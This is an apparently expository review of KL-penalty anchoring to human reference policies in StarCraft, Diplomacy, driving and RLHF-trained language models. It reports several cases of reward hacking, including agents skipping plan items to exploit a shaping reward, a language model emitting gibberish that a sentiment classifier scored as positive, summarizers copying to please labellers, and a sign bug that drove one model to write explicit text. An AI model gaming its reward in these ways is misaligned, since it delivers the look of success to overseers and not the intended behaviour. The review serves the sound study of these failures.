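The number of recorded games mattered surprisingly little. Wang and colleagues trained imitation policies on 4,638, 15,579 and 105,034 games, and with the same training settings all three peaked at a win rate slightly above 70% against the Elite bot. Using about 17,000 games by stronger players raised the peak to around 85%. The largest set helped only with larger training batches. Han and colleagues found that copying the recorded games without reweighting gave a 68% win rate, since most recorded actions are routine.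 Giving more weight to rare actions and less to waiting raised it to 85%.

A small imitation set was enough to start from, but not to keep the variety of human play during reinforcement learning. When Han and colleagues copied AlphaStar's league at a smaller scale, with agents for the Zerg race, nearly all the agents settled on the same few ground units within five days, and other units, including aircraft, gradually disappeared. Starting from human play did not keep the agents out of the trap in Vinyals and colleagues' example. One possible reason is that the KL loss applied only to the first four minutes of each game, before many advanced units appear.

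Han and colleagues solved this by adding more human knowledge. They trained six extra imitation policies, each on games that featured a particular unit or strategy, and started some exploiters from them. They also wrote rules for a few critical situations. For example, an agent that sees signs of enemy aircraft should start on the buildings it needs for units that can shoot them down. A KL loss pulled the policy towards the rule, but only in those situations:

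loss = KL(π_rule ‖ π) in critical states, and 0 in all others

An agent may face such a decision once in thousands of steps, so learning the right choice from wins and losses would take a huge number of games. With these changes, agents in the league built a much wider range of units, and the main agent won nine of ten games against two players ranked at Master level, one tier below Grandmaster.

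Han and colleagues also varied how often the pseudo-rewards were active. When each was active 25% of the time, as in AlphaStar, the main agent drifted away from human build orders, and changing z eventually had little effect on its strategy. When all of them were always active, its build orders stayed close to the human ones, but it improved much more slowly and won few games against its earlier versions and the built-in bots. The comparison lasted only two days, so it shows slower learning but not necessarily a worse final policy. The result suggests that AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards were fairly harmless partly because they were too weak to keep the agent close to human build orders.

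Huang and colleagues found that agents also exploit the edit distance. When a plan was hard to follow, their agents built its common military units and skipped its critical items, like the agent in the example that never builds its Stargate. This is reward hacking of a shaping reward, and it happened even though the plans came from humans. The team wrote a stricter reward that credits correct items only up to the first mistake, so an agent that skips the Stargate gets credit for five items instead of 12. They also added a loss that raises the probability of building the missed item.

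The comparison of the two methods used six build orders that the main agent had been following badly. Agents trained with AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards never built the last item. Agents trained with the stricter reward and the added loss built it 50% to 80% of the time when they had got everything else right.

Huang and colleagues used this method only for exploiters. Wang and colleagues also trained some exploiters to follow particular plans, because exploiters with only the win–loss reward had trouble learning an early attack called the reaper rush. Once some exploiters could carry it out, the main agent learned a defence that also worked against people. Strong shaping does less harm in an exploiter than in the main agent, because nobody will use the exploiter as the final player. An exploiter that sticks to its plan too rigidly may lose games it could have won, but the main agent still practises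 against a strategy it would rarely have met.

Wang and colleagues' agent beat two professionals 2–0 each. In one match it built many Vikings, aircraft that can also fight on the ground, and used them as ground units. People seldom played this way, although some have since copied it. Huang and colleagues' agent, ROA-Star, played 20 games against each of three professionals and won 32 of the 60. Its win rate fell as the professionals learned how it played.

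Starting from human play prepared AlphaStar better for some human strategies than for others. Huang and colleagues point out that Grandmaster players beat it easily with uncommon strategies such as the Cannon Rush, in which a player builds defensive cannons near the enemy's base early in the game. They attribute this weakness to poor scouting, since AlphaStar rarely sent units to find out what its opponent was doing. ROA-Star has a network that predicts the opponent's strategy, and it receives another shaping reward when scouting makes those predictions more accurate.

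Some of the newest StarCraft bots use no reference policy. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives language models an hour to write a bot for the older game StarCraft: Brood War and improve it through practice games. Bots by the best model, GPT-6 Astra, won 7% of their games against three of the strongest bots written by people.

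## Staying close to human play in Diplomacy

AlphaStar's designers wanted it to win, and human play helped it learn how. In the board game Diplomacy, an agent also needs the other players to cooperate, and they will do so only if they can make sense of its moves. When those players are people, staying close to human play seems to be part of the goal.

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18. Each turn, all players write an order for each of their units and reveal their orders simultaneously. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, carry an army across water or support another unit, including another player's. Researchers usually score a draw by giving each player the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Seven equally good players would average 1/7, or 14.3%.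 Most research uses the no-press version, in which players can't talk and can signal their intentions only through their orders.

### Conventions that only copies share

A support order works only if it matches the other unit's move exactly. France can take a province with Germany's support, or Germany can take it with France's support. Either plan is an equilibrium, since neither player gains by abandoning it alone. But if they follow different plans, the attack fails. An agent trained by self-play, against copies of itself, may settle on either plan.

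This problem does not arise in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, because an equilibrium policy can't lose on average in a balanced game, whatever the opponent does. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues tested self-play in both settings in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021). Their agent, DORA, learned without human data or shaping rewards. In a two-player version, France against Austria, it averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after correcting for luck.

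In the seven-player game, DORA averaged 11% against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human data. SearchBot averaged only 1.1% against six copies of DORA. When two DORA agents trained from different random seeds each played six copies of the other, they scored only 7.5% and 3.2%. DORA had learned to play well with copies of itself, but its conventions differed from those of human-like agents and even from those of a DORA agent trained from another seed.

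A few recorded human choices can guide training to the right convention. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained ten agents to reach goals on a grid of roads. Separate runs settled on different sides of the road, and agents from incompatible runs did badly together. Adding an imitation loss on a small sample of the target group's behaviour made self-play much more likely to find that group's convention, although the sample was too small for imitation alone to work. The demonstrations here selected one of several policies that were equally good in training, whereas in Atari they sped up the search for a good policy.

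Forcing agents to match the data can also create false conventions. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. If the designer fixes one agent's choice at A, the other four can still settle on B, an outcome that would be unstable if the fifth agent were free to switch. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore suggest using the data only to initialize training, or fading out the imitation loss.

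### Searching with a penalty for unusual moves

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, by Jacob, Wu and colleagues, applies the KL penalty while the agent chooses its move. The method, piKL, starts with a reference policy that imitates human players. Each player in the search then maximizes its average reward minus the penalty.

The search considers up to 30 likely actions for each player, where an action is a full set of orders. It then runs many imaginary rounds of the current turn. In each round, every player draws an action from its current policy. A value network trained on human games estimates the results, and the search updates Q(a), the average reward that action a would have earned so far. The next policy is

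π(a) = exp( [Q(a) + beta × log π_ref(a)] / (κ + beta) ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The temperature κ controls how evenly the policy spreads its choices, and it falls towards zero as the rounds go on. Without a penalty, the policy would end up choosing only the actions with the highest Q. With one, the total temperature never falls below beta, and the policy approaches the reward-tilted reference.

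A match between two allies shows how this can remove an unwanted convention. They earn 1 if they pick the same plan and 0 otherwise, and the human reference picks plan A 90% of the time. If both follow the same penalized policy, its probability q of picking A must satisfy

q / (1 − q) = 9 × exp( (2q − 1) / beta )

At beta = 0.1, the players can still settle on plan B, which they would then pick 99.96% of the time. That solution disappears above a beta of about 0.18. Below that threshold, the result depends on where learning starts. At beta = 0.2, the players pick the human plan more than 99.9% of the time, so the penalty takes away almost no reward.

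Jacob and colleagues tested piKL in no-press Diplomacy with different values of beta, the weight on the KL penalty. At 0.1, it predicted human orders about as well as the human-imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that policy. At 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than unpenalized search against the same opponents and predicted human orders about 6% better.

In chess and Go, search anchored to a human policy also predicted people's moves slightly better than imitation alone. For chess players rated around 1900, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. The gain was larger for stronger players, probably because they plan further ahead, which a network that only imitates moves does not do. The chess and Go search implicitly uses the opposite direction of KL, but Jacob and colleagues did not find the exact form critical.

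### Diplodocus and the 200-game tournament

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, put the penalized search inside DORA's training loop. At each turn of self-play, the search chose the moves and produced the targets for the policy and value networks. The human reference stayed fixed. The value network learned to predict only the game score, so the search ignored penalties on later turns when choosing a move.

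Each player drew its beta from a set of values in every round of the search, instead of using a single beta. A player with a high beta acts much like the human reference, and one with a low beta mostly maximizes its score. The agent therefore learned to expect opponents who vary in how closely they follow common human play. The team trained Diplodocus-High with betas of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with betas of 0.0001 and 0.1.

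During actual games, both agents modelled all players with betas from 0.0001 to 0.1 but chose their own moves with a beta of 0.0001. On the first turn, they raised their own beta to 0.01 to make their openings more varied and human-like.

The tournament had 62 human participants, and each of its 200 games had six people and one agent. Everyone was anonymous, and the people knew that one player was an agent but not which. Four agents played 50 games each:

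| Player | Training | Average score, with standard error | Rank among 43 players with at least five games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with the human penalty | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Highest-ranked human | – | 25% ± 6% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with the human penalty | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to the imitation policy | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

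The rank comes from Elo ratings, which also adjust for starting country and opponents' strength. The error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. Its lead over DORA is much larger, and confirms with real people what the games against SearchBot had suggested. One flaw is that the contractor running the tournament ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

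BRBot learned to score as highly as possible against players that followed the imitation policy. In games among programs, where the margins were much narrower, it averaged 18%, compared with 28% and 29% for the two Diplodocus agents. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute the difference to the imitation policy's blunders. People make fewer blunders, so an agent that learns to exploit them is training for opponents unlike the people it will face.

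An agent that started self-play from human play but had no penalty became worse at predicting human moves as training went on, and it averaged 15% in the games among programs. Its networks could forget human conventions, just as the Minecraft and NetHack agents forgot their skills.

Cicero, which plays the full game with written negotiation, combined a similar planner with a language model. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues trained the planner's policy and value networks by self-play, with a penalty for deviating from human behaviour. In 40 games in an anonymous online league in 2022, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. According to *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), a 2024 analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero's success came mainly from its strategy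 rather than its communication.

The approach also worked in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that their agent did better than expert players when teamed with a varied group of people. It also did better with expert partners than an agent trained as a plain best response to an imitation policy.

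### A strong move that nobody expects

Suppose that people make a certain standard move half the time and a surprising alternative once in 2,000 games. The penalized policy favours the alternative only if its Q is higher by more than

beta × log(0.5 / 0.0005) = 6.9 × beta

At beta = 0.1, the surprising move must add 0.69 to the expected score, which is almost impossible when the average score is 0.14. At beta = 0.0001, it needs to add only 0.0007.

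The penalty can help or hurt play by rejecting the move, depending on why the move's Q is high. Suppose France supports an attack that Germany would make if it were a copy of the agent. A human playing Germany has no reason to expect the support and attacks somewhere else, so France's order is wasted. Here the penalty helps by rejecting a move whose value self-play overestimated.

If the surprising move captures a centre whatever the other players do, it works even if nobody understands it. If an enemy could have blocked it, surprise makes it more likely to succeed. In both cases the penalty wrongly rejects a good move, because it depends only on how often people make the move, not on why they avoid it.

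Diplodocus reduces this problem by applying strong penalties mainly to its model of the other players. If the search predicts that a human playing Germany will attack elsewhere, the useless support gets a low Q without any penalty on France. The capture keeps its high Q, and the agent's own beta is too small to prevent it. The search can still miss the capture if the policy network does not include it among the 30 candidates.

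One of three experts who reviewed anonymized games wrote that Diplodocus-Low made some unexpected moves that were "outright stronger than a human player would make". Another called the same agent very weak because it abandoned its own position for risky adventures. All three chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which.

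### Driving like the other drivers

Drivers also rely on shared conventions, and a simple reward for reaching a destination omits most of them. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained simulated cars by self-play with a KL loss toward a policy that imitated 30 minutes of human driving. In new traffic scenes where the other vehicles replayed recorded human trips, the cars collided in 14.65% of trials, compared with 27.30% without the KL loss.

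Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated the idea with 20 billion steps of self-play. The reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They compared the results with those of a model that had learned mainly by imitation, from 52 days of driving:

| Measure | Self-play alone | Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | Imitation model |
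| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collisions caused by the car | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Leaving the road | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Realism score (higher is more human-like) | 0.680 | 0.725 | 0.755 |

The reference policy alone completed only 37% of trips without an accident, while the policy trained with it completed 97%. Adding more human data made little difference to collisions. The replayed vehicles can't react to the car, so these figures measure how well it fits around fixed human trips, not how well it would negotiate with a person. *SPACeR* (2025) instead used a large pretrained traffic model as the reference and produced more realistic driving than earlier self-play. Its networks were about 50 times smaller than leading imitation models.

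### Whether the anchor conveys a goal

The goal of Diplodocus in Diplomacy was still a high score, so its results are weak evidence that a reference policy can convey a goal and not just a way to reach one. The reference mainly helped the agent predict how other players would behave, which it could not learn from self-play. If it could have played millions of games with people, it would have learned their conventions from the score alone. The penalty for departing from the reference in its own moves was tiny, which also suggests that acting like a person had little value in itself.

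The driving agents support the argument better. Discounting makes an early arrival worth more, so self-play alone produced cars that rushed to their goals in 3.8 seconds on average. With the human reference, they took 6.4 seconds, kept more distance and gave way at junctions. No reward term specified any of this behavior. Some of it helps avoid collisions, but the slower pace also reflects people's preference for arriving on time rather than as fast as possible, which the designers had left out of the reward.

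The penalty passes on human faults in the same way. In the 2024 experiments, cars left the road more often as the weight on the KL loss increased, which Cornelisse and Vinitsky attribute to copied mistakes. In the 2026 experiments, using a reference trained on only 10 minutes of driving raised the total collision rate from 2.7% to 3.9%, even though the car caused fewer of the collisions. A designer who uses the reference to fill gaps in the reward therefore still needs the reward to penalize these faults strongly enough to outweigh the KL penalty's pull toward them.

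## The KL penalty in language models trained on human preferences

The rewards for the driving agents left out much of what makes good driving, and the human reference supplied some of what was missing. The gap is far larger for text, because nobody can write a formula that scores an answer for helpfulness or a story for style. Developers ask people to compare outputs, train a network to predict their choices, and use its predictions as the reward. That network is reliable only on text similar to its training data. A KL penalty keeps the language model close to the model it started from, so it mostly keeps writing text that the network can score reliably.

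### From melodies to conversation

Researchers first tried this on music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. The melodies it produced wandered, and 63% of their notes belonged to excessive repetitions. The team wrote rewards based on a composition textbook, for instance for staying in key and for repeating motifs. They did not trust these rules to define a good tune, so they kept a frozen copy of the original network as the reference and maximized the total, over all notes, of

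reward / c + log π_ref(a|s) − log π(a|s)

Multiplying the objective by c gives the usual KL-penalized objective, with c as beta. The term log π_ref favours notes that are likely in real songs, and the term −log π favours spreading probability over several notes. The sum of the two terms, averaged over notes sampled from π, is minus the KL divergence from π to π_ref.

Excessive repetition fell to almost nothing, and listeners found the new melodies significantly more pleasing than the original network's. A network trained only on the rules drifted so far that the reference assigned its notes about the same probability as random picks from the 38 options.

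The same method worked less well on molecules, which the network generated as strings of letters. The reward favoured valid, drug-like molecules that are easy to make. The network exploited it by repeatedly generating a lone nitrogen atom or long chains of carbon, until the team added penalties for both. The final network still generated simpler molecules than the original, and a standard score for drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Carbon is very common in real molecules, so the reference gave it a high probability and the KL penalty did little to discourage it.

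Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) then applied the KL penalty to chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They rewarded a bot for signs that the user was enjoying the conversation, such as positive words, long replies and laughter, and for asking questions. Without the penalty, the bot asked a question every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, producing phrases like "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it wrote plausible sentences that were more polite and cheerful than before reinforcement learning.

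People rated the penalized bots' quality at 2.3 to 2.6 out of 7, compared with 1.9 for the bot without the penalty. The penalized bots drew more positive reactions than the reference but got no better quality ratings than it did. The penalty prevented damage but did not make the reward a good measure of conversation. It helped partly because the bots learned only from recorded conversations, so they could not try out an overvalued reply and find that it failed. DQfD's margin loss addresses the same problem in Atari games.

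### A reward learned from comparisons

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the hand-written rewards with a learned one in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive or vividly descriptive style, or to summarize news articles and Reddit posts.

For each prompt x, a labeller saw four outputs and picked the best. The team then trained a reward model, a copy of GPT-2 that outputs one number r(x, y) for an output y, to minimize

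loss = −log( exp(r(x, y_best)) / Σ exp(r(x, y_i)) )

where the sum covers all four outputs. Under this loss, a difference in reward stands for the odds of a labeller's choice. If one output scores 1.1 higher than another, the model predicts that people prefer it about 3 to 1, since exp(1.1) is about 3.

The language model then trained by reinforcement learning on a modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − beta × log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

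The reference π_ref is the model before reinforcement learning. The logarithm is a sum with one term per token. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which each token's reward includes that token's part of the penalty, and the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score.

Suppose the model has learned to write cheerfully and produces "He smiled at them." The reward model scores the sentence at 1.5, and beta is 0.1. With invented probabilities, the calculation is:

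| Token | Probability under trained model | Probability under reference | Log of the ratio | Reward for the token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 | −0.07 |
| smiled | 0.30 | 0.02 | 2.71 | −0.27 |
| at | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| them | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.29 | +0.03 |
| . | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 1.5 − 0.04 = 1.46 |
| Total | | | 3.52 | 1.15 |

The sentence is about 34 times as likely under the trained model as under the reference, so the penalty lowers its reward by 0.35. Most of the penalty comes from "smiled", where the trained model differs most from the reference. The word "them" adds a small bonus because the trained model is less likely than the reference to write it. The total penalty for a single sentence can be negative, but the average over many samples can't be.

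Ziegler and colleagues found that two training runs with the same beta could end up at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks they therefore picked a target KL and let a controller adjust beta after each batch:

error = (measured KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new beta = beta × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 9, the error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, so beta rises by 2%. At that rate, beta takes 35 batches to double. The scale of the reward doesn't matter in the long run, because the optimum depends only on r/beta, and if every reward doubles, the controller eventually doubles beta too. When the KL is below the target, the controller lowers beta until the reward pulls the model further from the reference.

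The KL targets were 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for positive text. For summaries, the team instead used a fixed beta of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that most later systems have also used a fixed value. Its own runs used 0.05, or 0.0325 with larger reward models.

### What the penalty was for

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, which keeps the model's outputs varied. It also keeps the outputs in the range where the reward model is valid, since that model learned from text written by the reference. In the style tasks, the penalty is also part of the task definition, because labellers judged only whether continuations were positive or descriptive, and the team relied on the penalty to keep them coherent and on topic.

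The last reason matters most for whether a penalty distorts the task. The designers wanted text that was both cheerful and a sensible continuation, but r measured only cheerfulness, and the reference policy supplied the second requirement. If r had been the whole goal, any pull away from its maximum would have distorted the task.

To show the effect of omitting the KL penalty, the team trained a model without it, using as the reward the score of a classifier that had learned to recognize positive product reviews. The model answered nearly every prompt with the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave the model's outputs an average score equivalent to 99.97% positive.

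A second model was trained with an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty. Its outputs varied a little more but had the same average score and were still gibberish, because far more word sequences are gibberish than readable text. An entropy bonus contains only the −log π term of the penalty, so readable text must depend on the other term, log π_ref, which lowers the reward for words to which the reference policy assigns low probability.

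The new model was trained with the KL penalty and a reward model based on 5,000 human comparisons. Labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for positive text and 86% for descriptive text.

### The night the signs flipped

During this work, a code change introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues say that this alone would normally have produced gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model pursued negative sentiment while staying close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests copying Toyota's Andon cord, which lets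 any assembly-line worker stop production, so that any labeller could halt such a run.

The penalty still worked after both signs were flipped, probably because one error reversed the whole modified reward, including the penalty, while the other reversed the penalty alone. The two reversals of the penalty cancelled out, leaving −r − beta × log(π/π_ref). If the model had trained on −r + beta × log(π/π_ref), it would have earned reward for departing from the reference and should have produced gibberish.

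The incident completes a set of comparisons that show what each term does:

| Reward | KL term | Text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximized | Penalizes distance from the reference | Fluent and positive |
| Maximized | None | Gibberish that scores as positive |
| Reversed | Rewards distance from the reference | Incoherent, as the team would have expected |
| Reversed | Penalizes distance from the reference | Fluent and as bad as possible |

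The KL penalty determined whether the text read like English, and the reward determined what it was about. The reference policy did not give cheerful or decent text enough extra probability to offset a reward for the opposite. The optimum in the last row is the reference with each probability multiplied by exp(−r/beta), so the lowest-rated texts get the largest multiplier.

A KL budget also allows larger changes in behavior than it may seem to. A model that writes only one kind of text, but otherwise keeps the reference's probabilities, has a KL divergence from the reference of log(1/p), where p is how often the reference writes that kind of text. At 10 nats, the team's target for positive text, p is about 1 in 22,000. The model could therefore write only explicit text and stay within the target if the reference writes explicit text at least once in about 22,000 samples.

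### Summaries and InstructGPT

The penalty was also too weak to prevent a less dramatic failure in summarization. After training on 60,000 comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues' model wrote its summaries almost entirely by copying. Whole sentences from the source made up 98% of its summaries of news articles and 71% of its summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people. They were instructed to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and OpenAI concluded that they saved time by choosing summaries they recognized as copied.

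The reference already copied about 8% of its sentences when summarizing news. Making the policy certain to copy a given sentence therefore adds about log(1/0.08), or 2.5 nats, to the KL divergence, and at a beta of 0.1 the penalty is a quarter of a unit of reward. Ziegler and colleagues had scaled the reward model's scores to a standard deviation of 1, so a modest preference for copying among labellers was enough to outweigh this penalty. Starting from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries cut copying to 30% and 6%, but also made the summaries less accurate. The researchers judged 20 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 29 of 30 from the copying model.

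*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained summarizers with a range of KL penalties and found that people's ratings rose and then fell as the model moved further from the reference. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied the same effect and found that the penalty acted much like stopping training early.

To build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by about 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Reinforcement learning then started from this model's weights, with a KL penalty (beta of 0.02) for moving away from the model. OpenAI included the penalty to limit over-optimization of the reward model. Labellers preferred the final model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

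But the penalty did not preserve everything that GPT-3 could do. After reinforcement learning, the model did worse on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. The team called this an alignment tax and added a third anchor, a loss on ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data:

objective = average of [ r − beta × log(π/π_ref) ] + 27.8 × average of log π(pretraining text)

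This removed most of the decline, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and on two reading tests. Raising beta instead sharply lowered the reward and never fully restored the reading scores. Using GPT-3 as the reference policy gave similar results.

The reason is probably the same one that made kickstarting fail in Montezuma's Revenge. The KL penalty applies only to answers the model writes during training. Here the model was answering customers' requests, most of which called for open-ended writing, so the penalty did not directly discourage it from forgetting skills that the requests seldom required. The pretraining loss covers a much wider range of text, just as the cloning loss covered rooms that the Atari agent had not yet reached. The team used eight pretraining examples for every training answer.

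### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the objective in all these systems is sensible because of the KL penalty, even though the penalty looks like a safety measure added to a reward.

Korbak and colleagues begin with the objective that has no KL penalty. Its optimal policy puts all probability on the single text with the highest reward, or divides it among texts that tie for the highest reward. This would be true even if exploration were thorough and the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They call this distribution collapse and argue that nobody wants it from a language model, which should produce a range of good texts.

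With the penalty, the optimum is the reward-tilted reference, and this has the same form as Bayes' rule:

| Bayes' rule | KL-penalized training |
| --- | --- |
| Prior | π_ref(y), how likely the text was before any feedback |
| Likelihood of the evidence | exp(r(y)/beta) |
| Posterior | π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/beta) / Z |

For example, suppose r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and the reference writes acceptable text 80% of the time and offensive text 20%. A classifier gives every acceptable text a 95% chance of being inoffensive and every offensive text a 5% chance. At beta = 1, the two weights are 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 and 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, so after rescaling, 98.7% of the text is acceptable. The resulting distribution is the reference's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. The probability of every acceptable text rises by the same factor, so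 the acceptable texts stay as varied as they were.

Training reduces the KL divergence between the policy and this posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference, which means approximating a distribution that is hard to compute with the closest one a given model can represent.

The argument explains why the penalized models stay fluent and varied. It also connects training to methods that don't change the weights, such as discarding unacceptable outputs and sampling again, which draws from a posterior of the same kind. Finally, it distinguishes defining the wrong target distribution from defining the right one and failing to reach it. Ziegler and colleagues' models had the second problem on the review-classifier task. After the usual two million training samples, their reward was well below the best achievable at the same KL, and longer training closed most of the gap.

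Korbak and colleagues go further and doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework. Reinforcement learning without a divergence to minimize leads to collapse, while methods that minimize a forward KL to the same kind of target work well without being reinforcement learning. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), develops this into a general view of alignment as conditioning a model on evidence about what people want. Its experiments suggest that using feedback throughout pretraining tends to work better than adding it only afterwards.

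However, Bayes' rule gives good conclusions only from sound evidence. If the reward model scores gibberish highly, the update counts that score as evidence that the gibberish is good. The model with the reversed reward also performed a valid update, but on evidence that was the opposite of the truth. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is only a proxy for human preferences and that language models can exploit its errors.

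The prior can also mislead, because a language model's probabilities reflect how common a text is rather than how good it is. A widespread misconception therefore starts out more probable than a rarely stated truth. Variety is also not always a benefit. Korbak and colleagues concede that in translation or summarization a user may want only the best output, but argue that a full distribution still helps there, for instance by showing how uncertain the model is.

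Beta determines how much weight the evidence gets. Since exp(r/beta) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/beta, halving beta from 1 to 0.5 squares the likelihood, as if a second, independent classifier had given the same result. In the example above, this raises the share of acceptable text to 99.9%. But halving beta adds no new evidence, so if the classifier is wrong, it only strengthens the error.

InstructGPT's reward model scores were log odds, so its beta of 0.02 corresponds to raising the preference odds to the power of 50. If labellers prefer one answer to another 3 to 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds between them by 3⁵⁰, or about 10²⁴. The reference probabilities of long answers can differ by that much, so the prior still has some influence. But a factor that large is hard to defend as a measure of the evidence from one comparison. Developers instead choose beta by trying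 several values and keeping the one that gives the best results. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on such settings.

### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

According to Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most implementations of this method still used a KL penalty toward a reference policy as of 2026, while many other ways of restraining the model had lasted only one generation of models. The reference is usually the model after supervised training on instructions, but it can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

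Changing the reference partway through weakens the anchor. If each round of training reaches its optimum and the next round uses the result as its reference, then after k rounds with the same reward the policy is proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(k × r(y)/beta)

A single round with beta divided by k would give the same result. In Bayesian terms, training for k rounds counts the same evidence k times. Resetting the reference makes more sense if new labels arrive between rounds.

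*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) updates the reward model as well, correcting it for the text that the policy now writes. The experiments measure results with a separate reward model instead of human judges. By this measure, tuning beta improved the results of ordinary training, but correcting the reward model improved them more. If the penalty's main purpose is to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, extending that range is an alternative to constraining the policy. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) instead changes the learning algorithm, building the penalty into its estimates of each token's value, and compares the new algorithm with standard training at a range of penalty weights.

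Many developers now skip the reward model entirely and use direct preference optimization, or DPO, which still contains the same anchor. The formula for the reward-tilted reference can be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = beta × log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + beta × log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when a labeller compares two of them. DPO therefore trains the language model directly on pairs of a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

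loss = −log σ( beta × [ log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ] )

No explicit penalty appears, and the model need not write any answers during training. Beta and the reference have moved inside the loss.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so it can fall even when the model becomes less likely to write either one. For example, if the log-probability of the preferred answer falls by 2 nats and that of the rejected one by 5, the loss at beta = 0.1 drops from 0.69 to 0.55. Lambert describes how some developers add a term that rewards a high probability for the preferred answer. Like InstructGPT's pretraining loss, this term anchors the model to particular text because the comparison with the reference alone did not keep it close to that text.

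## Whether the KL penalty prevents reward hacking

To test whether the KL penalty protects against a reward model's errors, researchers need a second, better measure of quality that they can apply at many points during training. Human ratings on that scale would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, three OpenAI researchers used a large reward model instead of human raters.

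### A reward model in place of people

The stand-in, called the gold reward model, was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. The team used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then trained language models on a proxy's scores and plotted the proxy and gold scores against the KL divergence from the starting model.

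The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the starting model scores zero, the gold curve closely fits

gold reward = d × (a − b log d)

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. The peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gold score returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), where the KL divergence is 7.4 times as large. If the score peaks at 10 nats, the formula predicts that a model 74 nats from its starting point is no better than it was before training.

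Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When the team added one and varied its weight, the gold score at a given distance stayed the same. Penalized models stopped at a shorter distance, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. The proxy score at a given distance was higher with the penalty, which widened the gap between the two scores. The penalty probably discourages changes that don't raise the proxy score, leaving more of the distance for changes that do, including exploits.

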